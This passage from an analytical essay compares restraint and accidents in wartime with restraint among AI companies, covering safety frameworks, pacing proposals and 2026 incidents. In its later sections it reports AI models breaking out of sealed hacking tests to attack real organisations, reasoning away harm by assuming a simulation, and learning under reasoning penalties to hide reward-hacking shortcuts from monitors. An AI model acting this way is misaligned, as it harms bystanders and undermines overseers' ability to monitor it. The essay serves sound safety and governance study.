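Brands acknowledges several near misses during the missile crisis but stresses that both governments drew back because they didn't think the stakes were worth a nuclear war. That is a good argument about decisions that reach the top, but it's weaker for Volk Field, where the outcome depended on an officer with a car rather than on either government. A sceptic could fairly reply that several more mistakes would have to follow before armed fighters over Wisconsin led to a war. So we can't infer much about the level of risk from a list of near misses unless we know how many safeguards were left each time.

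The absence of a nuclear war doesn't prove that the risk is low either, but it does make very high risks implausible. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been constant and above 3.8 per cent, the chance of getting through the 77 years since then without one would have been below 5 per cent. Modern Diplomacy's *Assessing the Risks of Unintentional Nuclear War* (2025) therefore goes too far when it argues that, with no past cases to count, scientific predictions of the odds are logically impossible. Still, a risk of 3.8 per cent a year would mean an 86 per cent chance of war over the next 50 years, and the record alone can't distinguish between that and almost no risk.

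Survival also biases the record. If a false alarm had led to a war that killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it, so anyone who looks back will find no such war, however dangerous the past was. This bias matters less for smaller disasters. An accidental nuclear explosion in one city would have left survivors to record it, and no such explosion has occurred.

### Ceasefires and the laws of war

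Ceasefires allow a more direct comparison, because some include arrangements for handling accidents and others don't. In *Peace Time* (2004), the political scientist Page Fortna studied how long peace lasted after about fifty ceasefires in wars between states since the Second World War. Peace tended to last longer when the agreement included a demilitarised zone, peacekeepers, an outside guarantor or a joint commission to resolve disputes.

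Fortna argues that such provisions help partly by stopping accidents from escalating. A demilitarised zone, for example, keeps nervous soldiers apart. But it also makes a surprise attack harder, so longer peace isn't necessarily due to better handling of accidents. A joint commission is a better test of whether handling accidents matters, since it can investigate a shooting but can't physically obstruct an army.

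Enemies who set up a joint commission may be the ones who already want peace. Fortna tried to rule this out by accounting for how decisively the war had ended, how many people it had killed and whether the countries had fought before. Peace still lasted longer where agreements included such provisions. This makes it more likely that the provisions helped, although no researcher can fully measure how much two governments want to avoid another war.

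Compliance with the laws of war gives some idea of which limits are most exposed to accidents. Morrow (2014), in *Order within Anarchy*, compared compliance across the wars of the twentieth century and found it was worse on issues where individual soldiers could commit violations on their own. For example, a frightened soldier can shoot a prisoner, and a single U-boat captain could break the submarine rules.

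Morrow found that both compliance and reciprocity were stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. The stronger compliance could mean that only law-abiding states ratify. But the stronger reciprocity suggests that a treaty also helps each side respond to the other's actions, perhaps because both agree on what counts as a violation.

He also found that violations tend to come early in a war. If accidents usually started spirals of retaliation, one might expect violations to increase as the war went on. Early violations fit better with governments that never meant to comply, though inexperienced troops could also cause them. A U-boat torpedoed the *Athenia* on the first day of Britain's war with Germany. An accident that destroyed a rule in the first weeks would also look like an early violation, so timing can't show which explanation is right.

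### Which accidents get counted

Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* warns that analysts go wrong by focusing on the times states fight and ignoring the times they settle their disputes. The same bias affects the study of accidents. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 accidents end a restraint. If historians record 90 per cent of those 20 but only 5 per cent of the other 980, they will know of 18 accidents that ended a restraint and 49 that didn't. Restraint will appear to fail after 27 per cent of accidents, although the true rate is 2 per cent.

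The US Navy's count of incidents with Soviet ships is one of the few that tries to include harmless incidents. It recorded about 40 potentially dangerous incidents in the year to June 1983. If there were at least that many in each of the 11 years after the Incidents at Sea Agreement, there were at least 440 or so in all, and none ended the agreement. If each incident had more than a 0.7 per cent chance of ending it, the agreement would have been unlikely to survive that many. But captains caused many of these incidents on purpose, and the two navies had a special procedure for dealing with them. The risk per incident could be much higher for rivals without such a procedure.

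Fragile arrangements tend to have more incidents. Hostile neighbours keep more troops at the border, patrol it more aggressively and report more of what they see. They are also more likely to abandon an agreement deliberately. An analyst comparing arrangements could therefore find that those with many accidents collapse sooner, even if the accidents did not contribute to the collapse. A joint commission can distort the comparison in the other direction, because it encourages both sides to report incidents they would otherwise ignore.

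Most of the sceptics' evidence is about how wars start, but restraint can collapse without starting a war. Britain and Germany were already at war when bombs fell on London by mistake and when the *Athenia* sank, so neither case would count as an accidental war. Retaliating in kind is also a much smaller decision than going to war, so leaders who would never go to war over an accident might still abandon a limit within days of one, as Churchill did when he sent bombers to Berlin.

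## What restraint have AI companies promised, and what may they do if a rival lapses?

An AI company can drop a limit more easily than a wartime government can, because it only has to revise a document. This is usually a frontier safety framework, the company's published rules on the safeguards it will have in place before developing or releasing more dangerous models. The company writes and interprets these rules itself, and can change them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both set out what they may do if a competitor is less careful.

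### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, built around AI Safety Levels that each required their own precautions. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. The promise didn't depend on what anyone else did, so in prisoner's dilemma terms Anthropic had committed to cooperate unconditionally.

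Later versions loosened some details. In October 2024 Anthropic allowed itself six months instead of three between full assessments of improvements made after training, and in May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders. The promise to pause remained in place until version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version now in force, argues that the danger from AI depends on every developer, so if one company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

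Always cooperating invites exploitation, but a player using tit for tat stops cooperating only after the other side defects. Anthropic gave up its promise before any such defection because it expected to be exploited, and it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. That distrust could do more damage than the change itself, since a company deciding whether to hold back has to guess how long its rivals' promises will last, and Anthropic's promise lasted less than two and a half years.

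### What Anthropic promises now

In Version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay a model in two cases, both of which depend on competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match it, it will delay the model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also says it will try to match any clearly better safeguard it could adopt at similar cost, but it might not delay a model to do so.

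The promises to delay cover only what Anthropic calls highly capable models. Anthropic will consider its models highly capable when they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or when AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

Neither promise applies when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is when the temptation to race is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose, its board and a separate body of trustees must approve the risk report. The company must also discuss how its models and precautions compare with its competitors'.

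Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals is fragile because it doesn't apply if Anthropic lacks strong evidence that even one competitor is careful. Suppose four competitors are near the frontier and all are careful, but Anthropic has a 10 per cent chance of not finding strong evidence of this for each one. If those gaps in evidence are independent, the promise applies only about 66 per cent of the time.

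### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI says it may relax its safety requirements if a rival lapses, but it would have to justify doing so. When it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line, but OpenAI attached four conditions to it. The company would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed", and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

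The last condition keeps companies from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards. Suppose one could score safeguards out of 100, and a careless company dropped from 80 to 40. OpenAI could then go down to 41 but no lower, and a third company with the same rule would also have to stay above 40. But how far the others may drop still depends on the least careful company.

The condition about overall risk is easier to meet for some dangers than for others. If a rival's model already helps anyone make a biological weapon, a second such model may add little risk. But each model that might escape its developer's control adds a separate chance of disaster. If two models each carry an independent 2 per cent risk, the combined risk is almost 4 per cent.

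The table compares the two policies as strategies.

| | OpenAI's 2025 clause | Anthropic's version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **What frees the company** | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | A rival is close, and Anthropic lacks strong evidence that all close rivals are careful |
| **What it may then do** | Lower its requirements, within limits | Go ahead without the promised delay |
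| **Who judges** | OpenAI | Chief executive and a safety officer, sometimes with the board and trustees |
| **If the evidence is unclear** | Requirements stay | No promise to delay |
| **Separate rule for accidents** | No | No |
| **Way back** | None stated | The promise applies again once its conditions hold |

If a bug disables a rival's safeguards, the rival has, on a literal reading, released a system without comparable safeguards, even if it withdraws the model a week later. OpenAI's promise to confirm that the risk has really changed would probably rule out a response in that case, because a withdrawn model leaves little lasting danger. The promise would still allow a response to a leak of the model itself, because nobody can recall the copies and the danger would remain even if the leak was accidental. Anthropic's test is whether its rivals can make a strong case that their models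 are safe, and an accident can weaken that case as much as a deliberate breach can.

Ignoring whether a lapse was deliberate makes sense if the only aim is to judge how dangerous the world has become. It makes less sense as a way to keep other companies restrained, because a company that lapses by accident and repairs the damage may be treated the same as one that cheated.

### What state laws add

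California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028.

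A legal minimum makes it easier for a company to stay careful without falling behind competitors, because they must all meet the same requirements. In the prisoner's dilemma, this lowers the temptation payoff, which also lets players forgive more apparent breaches. However, these laws mostly require openness and let companies choose their own safeguards. A developer could weaken its protections considerably and still comply, as long as it published accurate documents and reported its incidents.

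The companies also separate their legal duties from their voluntary promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what California and the European Union require, while its Preparedness Framework, which contains the competitor clause, covers the company's own approach. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond or differ from its policy. California's law, as signed in 2025, penalises a company for breaking its own published framework, but lets the company change the framework if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore does more to discourage companies from secretly breaking their frameworks than from openly weakening them.

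A legal deadline for reporting incidents makes prompt disclosure a weaker sign of good faith to rivals, because disclosure is required, but it makes silence after the deadline more suspicious. Companies report to state officials, so a competitor may not learn of an incident in time for it to matter.

The penalties are small. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company the law covers. A fine that size would hardly deter a company that thought a few months' lead was worth billions. Embarrassment and the audits in Illinois may deter it more.

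### Proposals to slow everyone down

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a given level. They argue that America could usefully begin alone, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would then have less to copy or steal. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what pacing would involve.

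Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the most detailed proposal for restraint from inside a leading company. He wants development to slow down but opposes a pause, because he thinks that it would be infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In an essay that autumn, he asked companies to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, and Anthropic did so without waiting for others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then proposed legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the overall pace. He suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Such a wait would also give a company time to notice its own mistakes before they affected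 the next model.

Amodei thinks restraint can work without threats. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, the company asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This "race to the top" probably works best for inexpensive measures that recruits can see. Amodei admits that it works better for the leading company and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

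The federal government has asked for less. In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026: *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

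Two companies have also reported pauses. OpenAI's leaders wrote on 30 November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Amodei wrote the same day that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Both steps could be costly signals of good faith, but rivals can verify only part of them. Outsiders can see that a company has released nothing, but they can't see whether it has stopped training. A company that holds back a model can also still use it internally to build the next one.

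### Measuring the limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to agree on limits that they can express as a number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. The calculation starts from the probability *p* that the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next:

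loss = average of −ln *p*, and perplexity = e^loss

Better predictions mean a lower loss. The Rupture Brief gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 when its models began solving open problems in mathematics. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. A model with a perplexity of 2.7 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely text fragments each time.

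Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki's main argument for the measure is that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that later methods mainly put it to use. A company can also watch the loss fall during training and stop in time, whereas a nuclear test's designers learn its yield only afterwards. Accidental breaches should therefore be rarer than under the 150-kiloton limit.

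Comparing two companies' figures is much harder. OpenAI tests its models on its own private code, and Anthropic uses different code of its own. American seismologists had a similar problem when they applied a formula from Nevada to explosions in Kazakhstan. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score depends on training data and on how a model divides text into fragments. A shared test would help, but only as long as nobody trained on it.

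Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it misses what models learn in reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards them for good results. GPT-4o and o1, for example, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, notes that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a cap on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

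Other evidence supports this objection. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A cap just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress between them. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a cap would slow progress by studying models that anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models (likely range 35 to 75 per cent). If that held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take about 1.9 years under a cap. The delay could be shorter, because a capped company would put more effort into the later stages.

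Kaplan's second objection is that a company could very easily game the measure by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. The company could explain the change as innocent, since companies also change their data and methods for ordinary reasons. As in other cases, outsiders would struggle to tell an accident from a disguised violation, and here they would have no physical evidence to inspect.

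The remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic says that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some of its recent incidents. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI and has reasons to prefer other rules, but Mowshowitz had already objected that the cap would miss later training and that scores would be hard to compare.

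Kaplan would track three things besides loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together, the four measures would give a better picture of the danger but a less obvious line. Schelling's point about "no gas" applies here, because rivals find it easier to keep a simple limit than to agree on how to weigh four measures.

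A limit on computing power has the same trade-off. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to restrict how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. The simplest rule would count all of a company's computing, so that no company could avoid the limit by relabeling its work. Westover and Sheffield reject this rule because it would also restrict safety research. They instead suggest exemptions that err on the side of counting too much.

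### Do conditional promises help?

Companies that make conditional promises can argue that they are more likely to keep them. Anthropic abandoned its unconditional promise before a rival had tested it, and a company that expects to lose everything by holding back alone will probably abandon such a promise too. Rosendorff and Milner's case for escape clauses in trade agreements also supports conditional promises. Conditions can also encourage restraint, because a careless company that knows others will respond by moving faster can expect a smaller lead from cutting its safeguards.

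AI companies have already shown some reciprocity. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures although he thought they would help competitors. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to follow, and Kaplan did so within two weeks of Pachocki's essay, describing it as "responding in kind". But sharing figures is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying its best model.

Trade agreements support the exits in AI companies' promises less than they seem to, because a government has to give something up to use an escape clause. OpenAI would only have to admit publicly that it was lowering its requirements, and Anthropic would have to do even less, since it needs only to lack strong evidence about a rival. When an exit is this easy to use, a company that wants to go faster can treat a competitor's accident as a pretext. It would judge the evidence itself while having a lot of money at stake.

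Retaliation also does a different kind of harm here than in the prisoner's dilemma, where it hurts the player who cheated. If a second AI company weakens its safeguards in response to a rival's lapse, it takes away some of the rival's advantage but exposes everyone else to more danger. This makes a threat to retaliate less attractive to carry out and probably less credible, at least for a company that cares about the danger.

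The details of the clauses therefore matter more than whether they are conditional. OpenAI's clause would work better after an accident, because its requirements stay in place under uncertainty, though it needs a rule for restoring them afterwards. Anthropic could keep its conditions but reverse the default by promising to delay unless it had strong evidence that a close rival was unsafe. It would then risk falling behind a careless rival that hid its carelessness well, which is one reason the embedded evaluators would have to be inside every leading company.

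## How have AI companies reacted to accidental breaches so far?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google admitted that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. All but Meta have also reported accidentally breaking an informal rule against penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. In the reactions on record, companies paused work, checked their own records and published what they found, which looks more like contrition than retaliation. But these accidents gave rivals little reason to retaliate.

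### Security tests that reached the internet

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can break into computers. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model has to find secret information on another machine in a fictional company's network. Companies usually run these tests without the normal safeguards against hacking, to find out what the model can do. This approach is safe only if the test has no connection to the outside world.

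OpenAI was the first to report a breach. It said several of its models had escaped a sealed test through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found similar incidents. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

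| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| **21 July** | OpenAI's models had reached Hugging Face |
| **30 July** | Anthropic's models had entered three organisations' systems |
| **4 August** | An Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body |
| **August** | A Meta model had entered another company's systems |
| **9 September** | Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January |
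| **September** | Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems |

In the British test, the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, whereas in Anthropic's four incidents the access was a mistake. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew that the test machines were online. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and that everything around them was simulated. In one test, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website.

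Anthropic began searching for incidents on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and found the first three incidents the next day. It contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and went public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything, so Anthropic had a fair chance of keeping the incidents secret. India did not have that chance in 2022, because Pakistan already had the wreckage of its missile. However, Anthropic began searching only after OpenAI's disclosure, six months after the earliest incident.

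Anthropic's first search missed a breach. The company checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, four of them at the same organisation. But it overlooked a batch of records that also involved internet access and contained the January incident. It found the batch in August while collecting material for an inspection by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

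### Anthropic's second verdict

In July Anthropic judged that the incidents were mainly operational failures. It said the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It now also blamed the models for biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt to conceal evidence and no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task.

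The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation. To test whether this belief explained its actions, researchers edited the evidence the model had seen and restarted it from points in the original record. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

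Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted by the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. In July, Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism because the model was the newest of the three. But when researchers later reran the episode, the model usually continued attacking, which showed that its earlier restraint was partly luck.

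India also changed its account of the BrahMos launch, from a malfunction to human error. An offender that admits an accident early often doesn't yet understand it, and Anthropic says its wish to disclose quickly limited its first analysis. A revised explanation is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. Anthropic's revision made the company look worse, which makes the new account easier to believe.

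The incidents count as accidental violations because Anthropic's leaders didn't intend them, however one interprets the models' reasoning. They most resemble unauthorised action by subordinates. Training seems to have contributed, as it did when a U-boat captain sank the *Athenia*. Anthropic writes that security tests favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles.

Anthropic had also developed training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but it left early versions of them out of the training for the final Mythos 5. Staff worried that the exercises made the model lazy and found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now calls the decision a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of the model trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for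 the released model. The experiment supports Legro's view that an organisation's preferences can make accidents more likely well before one happens, though Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning.

### Changes to the tests

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then suspended outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also halted the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August. During the pause, it built a monitor that blocks a model's action, ends the task and alerts a person if the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online.

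Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. Testers should cut off internet access by default, check this before each test and make sure the task has a solution. They should also tell the model "You should not access the internet", rather than only that it has no access. The instruction still applies if the machines are set up wrongly, whereas the statement that the model has no access would then be false and may mislead it.

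These steps took time, but Anthropic had good reasons to take them regardless of what its competitors thought. Letting METR investigate is a better signal of good faith. Under the initial eight-week agreement, METR could examine records from before or after the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. An inquiry like that could expose a false account in a way that the Indian air force's inquiry into its own missile could not.

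The changes reduced the danger but did not remove it. Anthropic built a simulated test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so they may behave differently on the real internet.

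### The norm against penalising written reasoning

Most advanced models write out their reasoning before answering, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and companies partly rely on this text to find out why a model did something. It isn't always reliable. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the reasoning described the setting as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

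Models are often open about their intent to cheat. In March 2025 OpenAI described models that wrote "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. It warned that if developers penalise such statements, a model can learn to hide its intent and go on cheating. The penalty discourages honest reasoning, and leaving out the incriminating words may be easier for the model than giving up the shortcut. Mowshowitz concluded that developers should train a model on its results and never on the evidence they use to catch it misbehaving.

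In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues), which called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and recommended that developers consider how their training decisions might affect it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* likewise describes this fragility as a worry shared by researchers across the industry. The July paper was a recommendation, so what followed was closer to tacit restraint than to an agreement.

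A rule against grading the reasoning is a less clear limit than "no gas", because a company can influence the reasoning without grading it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that models don't sharply separate their reasoning from their answers, so penalties on answers can also affect the reasoning. A Redwood researcher guesses that this kind of indirect pressure has made the reasoning of Anthropic's models less revealing than that of OpenAI's, and that accidental grading is not the main cause.

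### Google's accidental experiment

Google learned the effects of penalising a model's written reasoning by doing so accidentally in a small training run that was not part of any product. A penalty meant to discourage the model from taking shortcuts also applied to its reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Cheng quotes the details from Google's safety report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

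Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who monitored only the words associated with cheating would have thought the problem was going away.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If shortcuts increased as much as the signs of them did, it would have taken 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Cheating words fell much more than that, which suggests that the model also described the shortcuts it still mentioned more briefly or in less obvious language.

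Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. But this is one small run and one comparison, neither designed as an experiment, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a leading model.

### Similar slips at Anthropic and OpenAI

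Anthropic has made this mistake more than once. Redwood Research reports that a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the grading system in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed the reasoning in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes for Opus 4.6. With Opus 4, the cause seems to have been confusion about whether the company wanted to avoid exposing the reasoning at all.

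Redwood Research argues that someone could have found the larger error by checking 100 random examples of what the grading system received. The arithmetic supports this, since a random sample of 100 would miss the error only about once in 4,000 tries if it affected 8 per cent of episodes. The same check would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of finding the smaller error.

In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning exercises for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the exercises for various faults and put them back only after repairing them. This breach, in which reasoning was exposed, was only one of several problems that led to the freeze.

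Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI had also graded reasoning by accident. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the training probably had no substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Google's result, since a small amount of accidental grading may have much less effect than a penalty aimed at the behaviour the model is trying to get away with.

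Outsiders learned of these slips because the companies reported them. Competitors can't inspect each other's grading systems, and a company that penalised reasoning on purpose could blame a software error if someone found out. Outsiders therefore learn more from a voluntary report of a slip here than from one about an unusually large nuclear test, which foreign seismologists can detect anyway.

### The response from rivals

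The clearest response by one company to another's accident was to imitate its disclosure. OpenAI's report led Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic publicly commended OpenAI and encouraged other companies to do the same. Anthropic later used details OpenAI had shared to build new safety tests. Companies can learn from an accident at another company without having one themselves, which the sides in the wartime cases could rarely do.

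Meta and Google made their admissions afterwards, though it is unclear whether they were responding to Anthropic's appeal. The companies also continued to compete. In July Anthropic listed ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's, and most of the differences favoured Anthropic. It said that the failures were mainly operational and that its newest model had behaved well, but its September assessment undercut both claims.

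Some people also responded by asking for limits on the whole industry. Clark described the July letter from AI company employees as a plea that followed "warning shots". The letter came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure but two days before Anthropic's, so Anthropic's incidents can't have been the public reason for it. In August, Anthropic said that the world would benefit from a coordinated, verifiable way to pace development as soon as possible.

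Anthropic's accounts mention no rival that relaxed its safeguards in response to these breaches. Google reaffirmed the norm on written reasoning in October, after Anthropic had publicly admitted to breaking it. However, a company could become less careful without telling anyone, for example by spending less time checking its training exercises, although OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause about careless competitors.

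Even if no company relaxed anything, the summer's incidents were a weak test of mutual restraint. Most of the relevant commitments were unilateral, so no company had promised to keep its tests sealed only as long as its rivals did. Most of the organisations harmed were bystanders. A competitor also had no sensible way to retaliate in kind, since letting its own models break into other companies would only have caused it trouble.

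Several companies had also erred within a few months of each other. Even contrite tit for tat, which normally retaliates, would have cooperated in that case, because none of them would have had the standing to punish the others.

Above all, no rival gained a lead. Anthropic lost weeks of testing and training to the break-ins, and a company that accidentally penalises written reasoning damages its own ability to monitor its models. Governments could similarly tolerate leaks from underground nuclear tests because nobody benefited from causing them. The norm against penalising reasoning may be stable because each company is better off keeping it whatever the others do, which is also why Gelman thinks the trench truces were stable.

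Calm in these conditions would reveal little about whether restraint among AI companies is robust. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that restraint is equally likely to be robust or fragile. If it is robust, the chance that nobody retaliates during such a summer is 99 per cent. If it is fragile, the chance is still 90 per cent, because nobody has much to gain from retaliating. Seeing no retaliation would then raise the probability that restraint is robust only from 50 to 52 per cent.

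The temptation would be greater if breaking the norm improved a product, for example if a model performed better when its reasoning was harder for people to read. If an accident produced such a model and a company kept it, competitors would have to choose between losing customers and giving up a way to monitor their own models. Anthropic faced a milder version of this choice when it released the more usable Mythos 5, and its rivals learned of that decision only in September.

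## What would an accident do to an international AI agreement, and which rules could contain it?

No international agreement yet limits how powerful an AI system a country may build. The United States and China have agreed only to discuss the risks and to set up an incident channel, a line for warning or questioning the other side about an incident. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise agreed on a hotline in June 1963, weeks before they signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests.

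### The channel agreed in September 2026

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the channel when he met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that it would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counted the New York talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries and placed them under the existing mechanism for trade disputes. Both governments announced the channel and a continuing dialogue at the end of that week, after a summit in Washington.

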